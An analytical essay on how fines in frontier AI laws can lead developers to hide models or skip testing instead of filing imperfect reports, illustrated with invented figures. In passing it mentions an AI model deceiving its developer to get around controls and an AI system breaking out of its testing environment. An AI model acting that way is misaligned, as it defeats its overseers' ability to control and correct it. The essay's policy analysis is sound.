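# How penalties can discourage AI developers from seeking oversight

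## What oversight asks of AI developers and where they can withdraw from it

Governments have begun to regulate the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, largely by requiring the companies that build them to supply information. Depending on the law, a company may have to register, publish a plan for managing severe risks, test its models for dangerous abilities, or tell an authority when something goes badly wrong. Companies that breach these duties can be fined. A company can reduce its risk of a fine by complying, but also by keeping the authority from finding out about its breaches. If penalties are badly graded, a company that takes part honestly but imperfectly can end up paying more than one that stays hidden. Economists study the general problem under the name of *marginal deterrence*, the incentive that a graded penalty scale gives someone to commit a lesser breach instead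 of a greater one.

### Why regulators depend on developers

Most of what a regulator would want to know about a new model exists only inside the company that trained it. The company holds the training records, the internal test results and the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Its staff may use the model before the public hears of it. Outsiders can test the model once it is on sale, but by then the company has already decided to release it and has added safeguards that mask some of its abilities.

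*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an "inherent information deficit between industry and government". It contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators can carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and with finance, where regulators get privileged access to new products. Its examples of regulators caught off guard include early drafts of the EU AI Act, which left out foundation models (the general-purpose models behind chatbots). Public records do little to close the gap. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when the paper was written, but it covers tangible harms from systems already in use, so it would not include a near miss during testing.

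AI companies also hold much of the technical knowledge, more than government does. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes how California responded by having companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, had set out this approach and noted "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry.

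Checking still depends on the developer, because only the developer can provide the access and time an evaluator needs. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarizes what evaluators should have under the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how a company can comply with the AI Act. The list includes, where appropriate, a view of the model's internal activity and written reasoning, a version of the model with few safeguards, and enough time, with at least twenty business days recommended before release.

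### Whom the laws cover and what they require

A law on frontier AI first has to define which companies it covers, and legislators mostly do this by the amount of computation used to train a model. This amount, counted in arithmetic operations, is a rough proxy for how capable the model will be. A *computing threshold* is the amount above which duties apply, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains models above the threshold in a given law. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". One advantage of thresholds is that a company can estimate its total before training begins, but this also lets a company plan to stay below the threshold.

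The EU AI Act covers any company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. In January 2026, Kodama and Chen wrote that the European Commission would begin enforcement in August 2026. California's SB 53, already in force, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is mostly similar to SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in the first half of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

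The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, was introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. As of early September, LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no action beyond referral to committee. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, argued for it by citing an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment the week it was introduced. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would require large developers to register with a new official in the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly audit. The very largest would also need a licensed outside verifier, and states could no longer impose new duties of the same kind.

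Much of the information these laws call for comes from tests. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as cyberattack or biology. An evaluator might test whether the model can break into a mock company network or find the errors in a laboratory protocol. The score depends on the model and also on *elicitation*, the effort put into drawing out its full ability, including how many attempts it gets, which tools it may use, and whether its safeguards are off. A low score alone therefore can't show whether the model is weak or the test was.

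In an *incident report*, a developer informs the authority of a serious event after it has happened. SB 53 requires one for each *critical safety incident*. These incidents include death or injury from loss of control over a model, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Under RAISE, the ordinary deadline is 72 hours. Under the EU Code, deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

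In California the deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the developer discovers it, so a developer that does not look for incidents may never have to report one. Another duty in SB 53 has the same weakness. Large developers must send the state, normally every three months, a summary of "any assessment" they have made of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. A company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize, though it must make one if its published safety framework, which SB 53 makes binding, commits it to doing so. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act remove part of the problem by not counting deception as a critical safety incident when it turns up in an evaluation designed to provoke it, so running the test does not create that reporting duty.

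### Five choices

Before a danger comes to the regulator's notice and the developer puts it right, the developer has to make five choices, in this order:

1. Enter the regime: register, notify the authority or apply for approval, as the law requires.
2. Test the model for dangerous capabilities.
3. Test with full effort, so that the result reflects what the model can really do.
4. Report what the tests, or later events, brought to light.
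5. Correct the problem.

Suppose Fennimore, a hypothetical company, is planning a model slightly above the threshold. It could legally reduce the training run to stay just below, and would then have no obligations to the regulator. If it instead trains the larger model and registers, its name appears on the public list, but it can still run no biology tests and truthfully state that it knows of no biological risk.

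Fennimore might instead test the model for one afternoon with the safeguards on. The model refuses most of the questions, and the evaluators mark each refusal as a failure, so the company can file a reassuringly low score. Or Fennimore might hire two virologists for a month and learn that the model can coach a novice through a hard step in growing a dangerous virus. It could then report only the average score across all its biology questions, which hides that finding. Or it could report everything, promise a fix, and ship the model with the fix half done. In each case, an official with a checklist could mark every step complete up to the point where the company stopped.

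*Avoidance* is anything a company does, other than complying, to lower the chance that the law covers it, that an authority detects it, or that it is sanctioned. Some forms of avoidance break the law and others are lawful.

If Fennimore stops at the last step, the authority has an accurate account of the danger and can act on it, but if the company stops at the first, the authority may not know that the model exists. Yet stopping late is easier to punish, because the company has supplied the evidence itself. An authority that simply pursues the cases it can prove will tend to fine the developers that completed the most steps.

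### The expected penalty

How far a fine influences any of these choices depends on the chance of having to pay it. The *expected penalty* is the sanction for a breach multiplied by the probability that the authority catches and sanctions the offender:

expected penalty = probability × sanction

A $50 million fine that is imposed on one offender in fifty has an expected cost of $1 million per offender, as does a $10 million fine imposed on one in ten. If thorough testing would delay a release at a cost of $4 million, neither fine makes the testing worthwhile on financial grounds alone, and the larger fine deters no more than the smaller one.

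A developer can change its probability of being caught, which the formula treats as fixed. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that an authority normally catches one offender in ten, and that a developer can spend $2 million on concealment to cut its own chance to one in fifty. Under a $10 million fine, concealment saves only $800,000 in expected penalties, so the developer won't pay for it. Under a $50 million fine, it saves $4 million, twice what it costs.

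Raising the fine from $10 million to $50 million therefore raises the full cost of a breach from $1 million to $3 million, of which $2 million is for concealment and $1 million is the expected penalty. Developers whose cost of complying lies between $1 million and $3 million now comply, as the legislature wanted. But the developer facing a $4 million delay still breaches, and the authority's chance of catching it has fallen from one in ten to one in fifty. Whether the authority ends up better or worse informed depends on how many developers are in each position and how much concealment costs.

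The arithmetic is crude because it assumes that developers care only about averages. A small company that one fine could bankrupt would give more weight to a slim chance of being fined. The arithmetic also leaves out reasons for testing unrelated to fines, such as not wanting to sell a product that hurts people.

Fines are seldom the only consequence a developer faces when it reports an incident or is found out. Kolt and colleagues list legal liability and damage to reputation among the obstacles to reporting. Under the FRONTIER Act, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan summarizes it, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer's own reports would be an obvious way for the Secretary to learn of such a risk. The *collateral cost* of a disclosure is the harm it does to the developer beyond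 any fine. A developer that reports its own incident may bear this cost even if the authority doesn't fine it.

### When a harsher penalty costs the regulator information

The central question is when a harsher penalty reduces what the regulator learns. Kolt and colleagues give reasons to expect that the regulator could learn either less or more. They warn that some developers may choose not to test rigorously if the law makes them hand over their safety results. But they also argue that sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting would give developers a strong incentive to set up processes for reporting in good faith.

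A penalty can deter false reports and still discourage testing, because reporting and testing are separate steps. A sanction for false reports gives a developer that has already tested a reason not to lie, but it doesn't encourage testing. If honestly reporting a bad result also hurts the developer, it can avoid both harms by not testing. Predicting a penalty's effect therefore requires knowing its size, which of the five choices it applies to, and what the developer would lose by stopping one step earlier.

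A good test would compare developers before and after a change in penalties, or under two laws that differ mainly in their penalties. If many training runs ended just below the threshold where oversight begins, that would suggest developers were avoiding entering oversight. Testing for withdrawal at the middle steps would require data on how many evaluations developers ran and how much effort they put into each.

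Reporting is the hardest step to study, because the number of reports means little without the number of incidents. If an authority doubles its fines and then receives half as many reports, developers may be having fewer incidents or reporting a smaller share of them. Finding out which requires a source the developer does not control, such as an audit, a whistleblower or a victim who noticed the intrusion.

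Hardly any evidence of this kind exists for AI developers. There are few of them, the laws are new, and RAISE has yet to take effect. Writing a little over a year after SB 53 passed, Singer and colleagues present the law as partly a means of generating evidence for later policy. Kolt and colleagues' warning about deterring tests is a single sentence in a list of challenges, without supporting data. It is plausible, and their team included people working at Google DeepMind, a leading developer, but it remains a conjecture about how companies would behave. Better evidence exists in fields with older reporting duties, such as environmental and financial regulation. How well it applies to AI developers depends on whether their costs of testing, hiding problems and admitting them are similar to those of a polluter or a bank.

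## How a penalty scale steers the choice between breaches

A company willing to break a rule can often choose how badly to break it, and the fine for one breach changes how attractive the others are. Cesare Beccaria, an Italian jurist, made this point about crime in *On Crimes and Punishments* in the 1760s. If two crimes do unequal harm to society but carry the same punishment, someone who expects to gain more from the worse one has no reason to choose the milder one. Beccaria proposed a scale on which punishments rise with the harm done.

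Two centuries later, economists started from nearly the opposite view. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, looked for the policy that minimizes society's total loss from crime, which includes the harm, the effort of catching offenders and the burden of punishing them. Fines add almost nothing to this loss, because the treasury gains what the offender loses, whereas detection takes police officers and judges. If offenders care only about the expected penalty, a government can cut the chance of conviction, raise the fine in proportion, and deter just as many people for less money. Becker concluded that, for such offenders, the chance of conviction should be close to zero and the punishment correspondingly high.

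Polinsky and Shavell point out in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005) that Becker did not formally put a ceiling on fines. Later writers added one and concluded that, on Becker's reasoning, the best fine is the most an offender can pay. Becker acknowledges in a footnote that offenders switch between offenses as the penalties change, but his main analysis leaves this out.

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, Stigler (1974) objected to extreme punishments because they can lead offenders to switch to larger offenses. A thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take $5,000. "Marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence," Stigler wrote, meaning that the expected penalty must rise with each step up in seriousness. It must grow at least as fast as the expected gain, so that nobody profits by moving to a larger offense. Stigler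 wanted both parts of the expected penalty, the chance of detection and the punishment, to rise with the gravity of the offense.

For an AI developer, hiding a model altogether is usually a more serious breach than filing a deficient report, since even a deficient report gives the authority the model's name and someone to question about it. Hiding is also the breach that an authority is least likely to detect, so the fine for hiding has to exceed the fine for a deficient report by enough to offset the lower chance of detection.

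### A developer with three options

Suppose Fennimore, the hypothetical company that was planning a model slightly above the threshold, has now trained it. The law covers the company, which has three options. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

- Full compliance costs 40, mostly for thorough testing and a later release.
- Taking part with a deficient report costs 15, plus a 50% chance of a fine, F.
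- Staying hidden costs nothing up front, but carries a 10% chance of a fine of 300.

Hiding has an expected cost of 0.1 × 300 = 30, and the deficient report has an expected cost of 15 + 0.5F. If F is 20, the deficient report costs 15 + 10 = 25, which is less than either 30 or 40, so Fennimore registers and files a poor report. Now suppose the legislature raises F to 100 to get better reports. The deficient report then costs 15 + 50 = 65, so hiding, still at 30, becomes the cheapest option and Fennimore files no report.

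The fine for a poor report, F, affects only which breach Fennimore commits. When F rises above 30, the company switches from filing a poor report to hiding. No value of F makes it comply, because hiding has an expected cost of 30 and compliance costs 40. To get compliance, the government has to make hiding more expensive. Raising the fine for hiding to 500 brings its expected cost to 50. If the authority instead doubles its chance of catching a hidden developer, to 20%, the expected cost is 60. With F at 100, either change makes compliance the cheapest option.

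| Fine for deficient report (F) | Fine for hiding | Chance of catching a hidden developer | Cost of compliance | Cost of deficient report | Cost of hiding | Fennimore's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 10% | 40 | 25 | 30 | Deficient report |
| 100 | 300 | 10% | 40 | 65 | 30 | Hiding |
| 100 | 500 | 10% | 40 | 65 | 50 | Compliance |
| 100 | 300 | 20% | 40 | 65 | 60 | Compliance |
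| 20 | 500 | 10% | 40 | 25 | 50 | Deficient report |
| 60 | 500 | 10% | 40 | 45 | 50 | Compliance |

Even changing every penalty by the same proportion can alter the choice. Stigler remarked that doubling or halving an otherwise appropriate schedule of penalties distorts the deterrence of small crimes. If the legislature halves fines of 20 for a deficient report and 300 for hiding, a deficient report costs Fennimore 20 and hiding costs 15. Under the milder law, Fennimore hides because the 15 it must spend to produce any report doesn't shrink with the fines.

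### The general condition

Write C for the cost of compliance and D for the cost of taking part deficiently, before any fine. Let q be the chance that the authority sanctions the deficiency, p the chance that it catches and sanctions a hidden developer, and H the fine for hiding. A well-graded scale puts the three costs in this order:

C < D + qF < pH

The expected penalty for hiding must exceed both the cost of compliance and the expected cost of flawed participation. The fine for flawed participation must also make a poor report cost more than a good one.

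A weaker condition is enough for a company that can comply at a reasonable price, because hiding only has to cost more than compliance. When F is 100 and H is 500, hiding costs 50, which is more than compliance (40) but less than a deficient report (65), so Fennimore complies. But a company that lacks the staff to run good evaluations, and can't hire them in time, has to choose between a deficient report at 65 and hiding at 50, so it hides.

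The understaffed company will report rather than hide only if H exceeds (D + qF) / p, which here is 150 + 5F. With F at 100, the fine for hiding has to be above 650, and every extra million on the fine for a poor report requires another five million on the fine for hiding. The legislature could instead leave H at 500 and set F between 50 and 70. Fennimore then still complies, and the understaffed company files the best report it can.

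### Why a flaw is easier to see than an absence

The factor of five is the ratio between the two chances of detection, 50% and 10%. These percentages are hypothetical, but there is good reason to expect a gap, because a developer that takes part supplies evidence against itself. An official can compare its report with its published safety framework or with what users discover after release, but can't make these comparisons if the developer hasn't filed a report.

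Economists speak of *general enforcement* when one activity can detect many kinds of violation. Polinsky and Shavell's examples are a police officer at the roadside, who may notice speeding or littering, and a tax auditor, who may find several infractions in one return. Reading safety reports is more like examining tax returns, and both methods miss anyone who never files.

Much of the theory of graded penalties assumes that all breaches are equally likely to be detected. In *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, Shavell (1992) found that sanctions may need to rise more steeply with harm when people choose among several harmful acts than when they can commit only one. This result requires every act to have the same chance of detection.

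Polinsky and Shavell illustrate this with two harmful acts. If people could not choose between the acts, the best expected fine for the lesser one would equal the harm it does, but when they can choose, the best fine is lower. Setting it slightly below that harm leads some people to commit the lesser act who would otherwise have committed neither, but their gain is about equal to the harm they do, so society loses almost nothing. The lower fine also leads people to switch from the worse act, where some of them were doing more harm than they gained. The fine for the worse act stays at the maximum.

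A lower fine for the lesser breach does weaken deterrence for some companies. Suppose a second developer can comply for 28, its other costs match Fennimore's, and the fine for hiding is back at 300. With F at 20, the second developer files a deficient report, because that costs it 25 and complying costs 28. With F at 100, it complies, but Fennimore hides. Setting F between 26 and 30 would lead the second developer to comply and Fennimore to file a deficient report, but a legislature would have to know both companies' costs to find that range.

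Shavell's conclusion changes if the authority can direct its effort at each act separately. The best sanctions are then equal, because the authority can raise the expected sanction for the worse act by searching harder for it. An AI regulator can do this only in part. It can read more reports with fairly little extra effort, but finding an unregistered model is a different kind of work. Suppose the legislature set a single fine of 500 for both breaches. To keep the three costs in the right order, the authority would have to sanction only 5% to 7% of deficient reports and ignore the rest. Setting a lower fine for deficient reports is simpler.

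Some breaches may deserve no penalty. In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) assumed that an authority monitors all acts at the same rate but can vary how often it prosecutes and how severely it punishes. They concluded that, for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does, and that some very minor acts should be legal. An AI law that followed this advice might not penalize a developer that supplies a missing appendix a day late. For more harmful acts, their conclusion depends on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment.

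The theory does not always support steeper penalties. *Criminal Choice, Nonmonetary Sanctions, and Marginal Deterrence* compares sanctions across different crimes and finds that, in the most general version of the model, a more harmful crime need not carry a greater sanction.

Some evidence suggests that offenders respond to graded penalties. In *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2017) combined the sentences of a representative sample of US prison inmates with measures of maximum punishment and monitoring costs across states over 50 years. Steeper sanctions were associated with less severe crimes, as the theory predicts. But the data describe individuals facing prison, and include only those who were caught, so they can't show whether steep penalties led other offenders to hide better, which is the worry with AI developers.

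### Paying to stay hidden

So far, the example has assumed that a hidden developer can't affect its chance of being caught. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) drops this assumption. In Malik's model, as *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* describes it, the chance of detection rises with the regulator's monitoring and falls with the violator's spending on avoidance. Avoidance costs money and produces nothing useful, so the highest possible fine is no longer necessarily the best.

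Suppose Fennimore can spend 25 on concealment, perhaps by training through a shell company on rented computers, and so cut its chance of being caught from 10% to 2%. If the fine for hiding is 300, concealment isn't worth buying, because its expected cost is 25 + 6 = 31, against 30 for simply keeping quiet. If the fine is 500, keeping quiet costs 50, compliance costs 40, and concealment costs only 25 + 10 = 35, so Fennimore conceals. The higher fine was supposed to make Fennimore comply, but it leads Fennimore to become five times less likely to be caught.

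The fine has to pass 750 before compliance becomes cheaper than concealed hiding. With a fine of 300, doubling the authority's chance of detection isn't enough either if concealment still removes four-fifths of that chance, because concealed hiding then costs 25 + 12 = 37. The authority would do better with methods that concealment can't easily defeat, such as rewards for informants.

Some evidence that regulated companies behave this way comes from environmental law. Heyes (1994) reported extensive but purely anecdotal evidence that firms in the United States and elsewhere had found ways to reduce their "inspectability" to environmental inspectors. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) modeled price-fixing cartels, for which fines had risen significantly over the previous decade. In their model, a higher fine leads firms to spend more on avoiding detection, and once detection is less likely,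 they may overcharge their customers by more. The effect appears only where the authority runs a *leniency program*, a published rule that reduces the sanction for firms that report themselves and meet set conditions.

### Caps, insolvency and reputation

A legal cap on the fine for hiding also limits the useful size of the fine for a poor report. If the law caps the fine for hiding at 300 and the authority catches one hidden developer in ten, the expected fine for hiding is 30, and any F above that makes a poor report more expensive than hiding. A legislature that can't raise the cap or improve detection may have to accept poor reports from companies like Fennimore as the best result available.

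A company's wealth also limits how much a fine can deter it. For a startup with only 100 to lose, a fine of 500 is the same as a fine of 100, since either takes everything. If the law sets F at 100 and H at 500, the startup faces an expected cost of 65 for a deficient report and only 10 for hiding. The law grades the two penalties, but the startup would lose the same amount under either, much as Stigler's thief faced the same punishment for a small theft as for a large one. When wealth limits fines in this way, Polinsky and Shavell propose adding the threat of prison. They argue that personal criminal liability for employees can be useful even when the employer could pay the fine, because a salary cut or dismissal may be too weak a threat to control what employees do.

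Damage to a company's reputation adds to each fine. If being caught hiding would cost Fennimore 200 in lost business, a fine of 300 has the effect of a fine of 500, and with F at 100 the company complies without any change in the law. But customers may also react to a deficient report. Suppose F, the fine for such a report, is only 20, but a published finding of deficiency would cost another 40 in sales. The deficient report then costs 15 + 0.5 × 60 = 45. If customers don't care about hiding, it still costs only 30, so Fennimore hides even though the legislature kept F low. Bad publicity favors taking part only if it hurts a company far more for hiding than for a deficient report, because the public, like the authority, discovers hiding less often.

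Reputational damage may also fall on the wrong company. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modeled a developer that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, focusing on everyday failures such as toxic output or unqualified advice rather than catastrophes. In the basic version, only the firms bear the reputational losses and regulatory penalties, which affect the developer only through the fees it can charge. Minimum safety requirements raised investment in the model, but strict ones also cut profits, which could drive the developer out of the market.

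### Unclear standards

Fennimore has so far been safe from fines once it has spent 40 on compliance. In practice, a developer may not know how much testing an official will accept as adequate, and the official may condemn a sound report. Polinsky and Shavell show that mistakes of this kind weaken deterrence. If honest companies also pay fines, the difference between what a violator and an honest company can expect to pay shrinks. Wrongly clearing a violator has the same effect. In their formula, the part of the expected fine that deters is

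(1 − a − c) × p × f

where f is the fine, p is the chance of detection, a is the chance of wrongly clearing a violator and c is the chance of wrongly convicting someone who complied. If a and c are both 20%, the expected fine keeps only 60% of its force.

For AI developers the damage is greater, because an official can misjudge a report only if a company has filed one. Suppose F is 100, H is 500, and a sound report has a 10% chance of drawing a fine. Compliance now costs 40 + 10 = 50, the same as hiding. If the chance rises to 15%, compliance costs 55 and hiding is cheaper.

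Uncertainty can also make companies more careful. Polinsky and Shavell note that people often do more than a standard requires so that they won't be found in breach of it. If Fennimore could remove the 10% risk by spending 5 more on testing, it would pay 45 in all and stay in the regime. So an unclear standard does the most harm when extra testing doesn't protect a company from a mistaken fine, for instance because officials disagree about what they are looking for.

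### Could one very large fine solve the problem?

Defenders of heavy fines can answer that a large enough fine for hiding would make it unprofitable, and they are right about the arithmetic. Even with concealment available, a fine above 750 makes Fennimore comply. For the understaffed company, whose deficient report costs 65 when F is 100, concealed hiding costs more than reporting only if the fine for hiding is above 2,000. A smaller fine would deter a company that fears large losses, because it would rather pay 30 for certain than take a 10% chance of losing 300. Polinsky and Shavell's two-act model also puts the maximum fine on the worse act.

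But this supports a high fine on hiding, and it doesn't support raising every fine together. Suppose the legislature starts with fines of 100 for a deficient report and 300 for hiding, and multiplies both by ten. Leaving concealment aside, Fennimore complies. The understaffed company compares 515 for a deficient report with 300 for hiding, and still hides.

A very large fine also has to be believable. Becker suggested that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe, in which case raising the fine lowers the chance that anyone pays it. Developers act on their own estimate of that chance, and a new authority has no record on which to base one. If Fennimore believes the authority catches one hidden developer in twenty, a fine of 500 has an expected cost of 25, and it hides. Polinsky and Shavell add that offenders may take a year or more to notice an improvement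 in detection.

Large fines can also weaken detection by leading governments to spend less on it. Becker described continuous pressure on governments to hold down spending on police and compensate with strong punishments. In his model, this trade weakens deterrence if offenders have a taste for risk, but otherwise does no harm, because detection matters only for its deterrent effect. An AI regulator also needs detection to learn which models exist and what they can do, and a fine it almost never imposes provides none of that information.

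Finally, a company might wrongly believe that its model falls below the threshold. If the law punishes this mistake as hiding, a huge fine gives companies near the threshold a reason to register just in case. It gives them an equally good reason to shrink their next training run until it is indisputably below the threshold, where the law doesn't apply.

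## What AI laws charge for each kind of breach

A company that can't comply fully will take part in oversight rather than hide only if hiding has the higher expected cost. AI laws set separate fines for failing to register, failing to report, giving false information and neglecting safety duties, rather than a single fine for hiding. A company that hides usually commits several of these breaches at once, so the cost of hiding depends on how the fines combine.

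California's SB 53 has applied since the start of 2026. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July (WSGR Data Advisor). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois's safety-framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. A consolidated text dated 27 July keeps a separate article on fines for providers of general-purpose models (reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*).

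The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

| Breach | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not registering | $10,000 a day | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No separate fine | $1,000 a day |
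| Not reporting a serious incident | Up to $1 million a day | Same ceiling | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Giving false information | Up to $1 million a day; $10,000 a day if in a registration | Same ceiling | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day if in a registration |
| Neglecting safety commitments | Up to $1 million a day | Same ceiling, if the neglect breaches the Act | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
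| Defying an official order about a dangerous model | Up to $10 million a day; up to ten years in prison if willful | Same ceiling | No such order | No such order |
| Who can seek the penalty | US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in | European Commission | State Attorney General | State Attorney General; a state agency for registration |

### The price of not registering

Under the FRONTIER Act (HB9925 on LegiScan), a large developer would pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, according to the bill's text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website. By the bill's definition, a large developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. At that minimum, it spends about $913,000 a day, so the fine would add roughly 1%. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety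 and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set the fine at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A developer that has avoided paying its share of the regulator's running costs also owes that share, but no surcharge.

Under the federal bill, a company could owe a hundred times as much per day for a flawed safety report as for never registering, but staying unregistered wouldn't release it from its other duties. It would still have to publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. Neglecting all three could cost up to $3 million a day, so the extra $10,000 for not registering would add little.

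The penalty for failing to register may not be limited to $10,000. The bill's general fine of up to $1 million a day applies to any violation of the section that contains the registration duty. A court could apply the general fine to a failure to register as well, or it could decide that the specific fine replaces it. New York and Illinois are clearer, because both add the daily fine to any other penalty under the law.

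The disclosure statement for registration gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but it doesn't list any models. A registered company can therefore keep a model secret without breaking the registration duty, though it would break the duties to apply its safety framework to every frontier model and to summarize internal risks. A model that only the company's staff use may be quite easy to conceal, even though a company that spends $1 billion on AI will struggle to conceal its own existence.

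So the low registration fine matters mainly when the company itself is hard to find, perhaps because it trains through subsidiaries on rented computers. A company that is easy to find could owe about $1.1 billion for neglecting the three duties above for a year. If the chance of discovery is only 1%, the expected cost of the same neglect is at most $11 million.

### Daily fines and one-off fines

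The FRONTIER Act would count each day a violation continues as a separate violation. The state laws cap the fine per violation and apply daily fines only to registration violations. A developer that concealed an incident for a year could owe up to $365 million under the federal bill and up to $1 million in California.

Even at the same daily rate, total fines partly vary with the type of breach. An official may spot the flaw in a published report within weeks, whereas a hidden model can go undetected for years and build up a much larger fine. Fennimore's invented figures show how much difference this makes: compliance costs $40 million, a deficient report costs $15 million plus a 50% chance of a fine, and hiding carries a 10% chance of a fine.

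Suppose the authority notices a deficient report after 100 days and a hidden developer after 300, and courts always impose the maximum fine. The deficient report draws a fine of $100 million, so its expected cost is 15 + 50 = $65 million. The hidden developer has neglected three duties for 300 days and would owe $903 million, including the registration fine. With a 10% chance of paying that, its expected cost is about $90 million. Fennimore complies, and a company that can't comply still does better to file a poor report than to hide. On these figures, the federal scale meets the condition for good grading.

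But it can easily stop meeting the condition. If courts impose a tenth of the maximum fine for every breach, the deficient report costs $20 million and hiding costs $9 million, so Fennimore hides. If Fennimore registers but conceals a single internal model, and the court counts only one neglected duty, the fine after 300 days is $300 million and the expected cost is $30 million, which is less than the cost of compliance. If Fennimore can spend $25 million to cut its chance of being caught to 2%, hiding costs $43 million. Fennimore would still comply, because compliance costs slightly less, but a company that can't comply would hide.

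State fines are too small for any of this to matter much. Suppose Fennimore uses its model only internally, publishes no framework in New York and doesn't register for a year. It could owe $1 million for the framework and $365,000 for the registration, so with a 10% chance of being fined, its expected fine would be about $137,000. If it instead published a defective framework and had a 50% chance of a $1 million fine, its expected fine would be $500,000. The expected fine for hiding is therefore smaller than the expected fine for a poor document, when it should be larger.

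Yet both sums are trivial beside the $15 million or $40 million that Fennimore would spend on taking part, so they can't affect whether the company does. If it hides, it does so to save the cost of testing, and it would still hide if the state multiplied every fine by ten. California's scale of fines leads to the same result and includes no registration fine.

New York and Illinois triple the maximum fine after the first violation. Higher fines for repeat offenders are common, but these may fall mostly on companies the state already knows. A registered developer has to submit documents several times a year, and after one fine, every later mistake can bring the higher fine. A developer that hid for five years could argue that it is facing its first violation. Neither law defines when a violation counts as a later one, so a court might treat the first missing document as the first violation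 and the rest as repeats.

The three state laws also reserve their main fines for large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clauses don't cover it, so it faces no fine under them whether it reports badly or not at all. The FRONTIER Act's general fine would apply to frontier developers of any size.

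### How the caps compare with revenue

A developer at the $500 million revenue floor takes in about $1.37 million a day. California scales its fines by the severity of the violation, up to a maximum of $1 million, which equals less than 18 hours of that developer's revenue. The $3 million cap for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois equals a little over two days of revenue.

These caps are also small compared with the gains from releasing a model early. A developer at the revenue floor takes in about $42 million a month. If a new model raises that by 2.4%, releasing it a month sooner brings in $1 million, which equals the maximum fine for a first violation. A 7.2% increase would cover the maximum for a repeat violation. These figures are revenue, not profit, so the true break-even points are somewhat higher, but a leading developer's revenue is also far above the floor.

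The FRONTIER Act has a second tier of *very large* developers, those that over three years have revenue above $5 billion and spend at least $10 billion on AI. At those minimums, a company takes in about $4.6 million a day and spends about $9.1 million a day on AI. A fine of $1 million a day would take more than a fifth of its revenue while the breach lasted. The $10 million daily fine for defying an emergency order exceeds its daily spending on AI.

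A penalty at the $1 million cap could ruin a company that only just qualifies as large, with $913,000 a day in AI spending and perhaps $46,000 a day in revenue. If neglecting one duty could ruin the company, it has little more to lose by neglecting them all. The bill sets no lower cap for smaller companies, and its penalty clauses don't list factors for a court to weigh when setting a penalty below the maximum.

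Fines under different laws could also add up. A developer operating in all three states might owe a fine to each for the same missing framework. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" of the same kind, but it isn't clear whether "new" includes laws that states have already passed.

### One ceiling for every breach in the EU

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). For companies with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum is the 3% figure, or about eleven days of revenue, which is far heavier than any penalty in the state laws.

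The same maximum fine applies whether a provider infringes the Act, withholds a document, supplies misleading information, ignores a measure the Commission has requested, or refuses access to a model, provided it acted intentionally or negligently. A company that refuses to let officials examine its model therefore faces the same maximum as one that allows the examination and is found to have infringed the Act.

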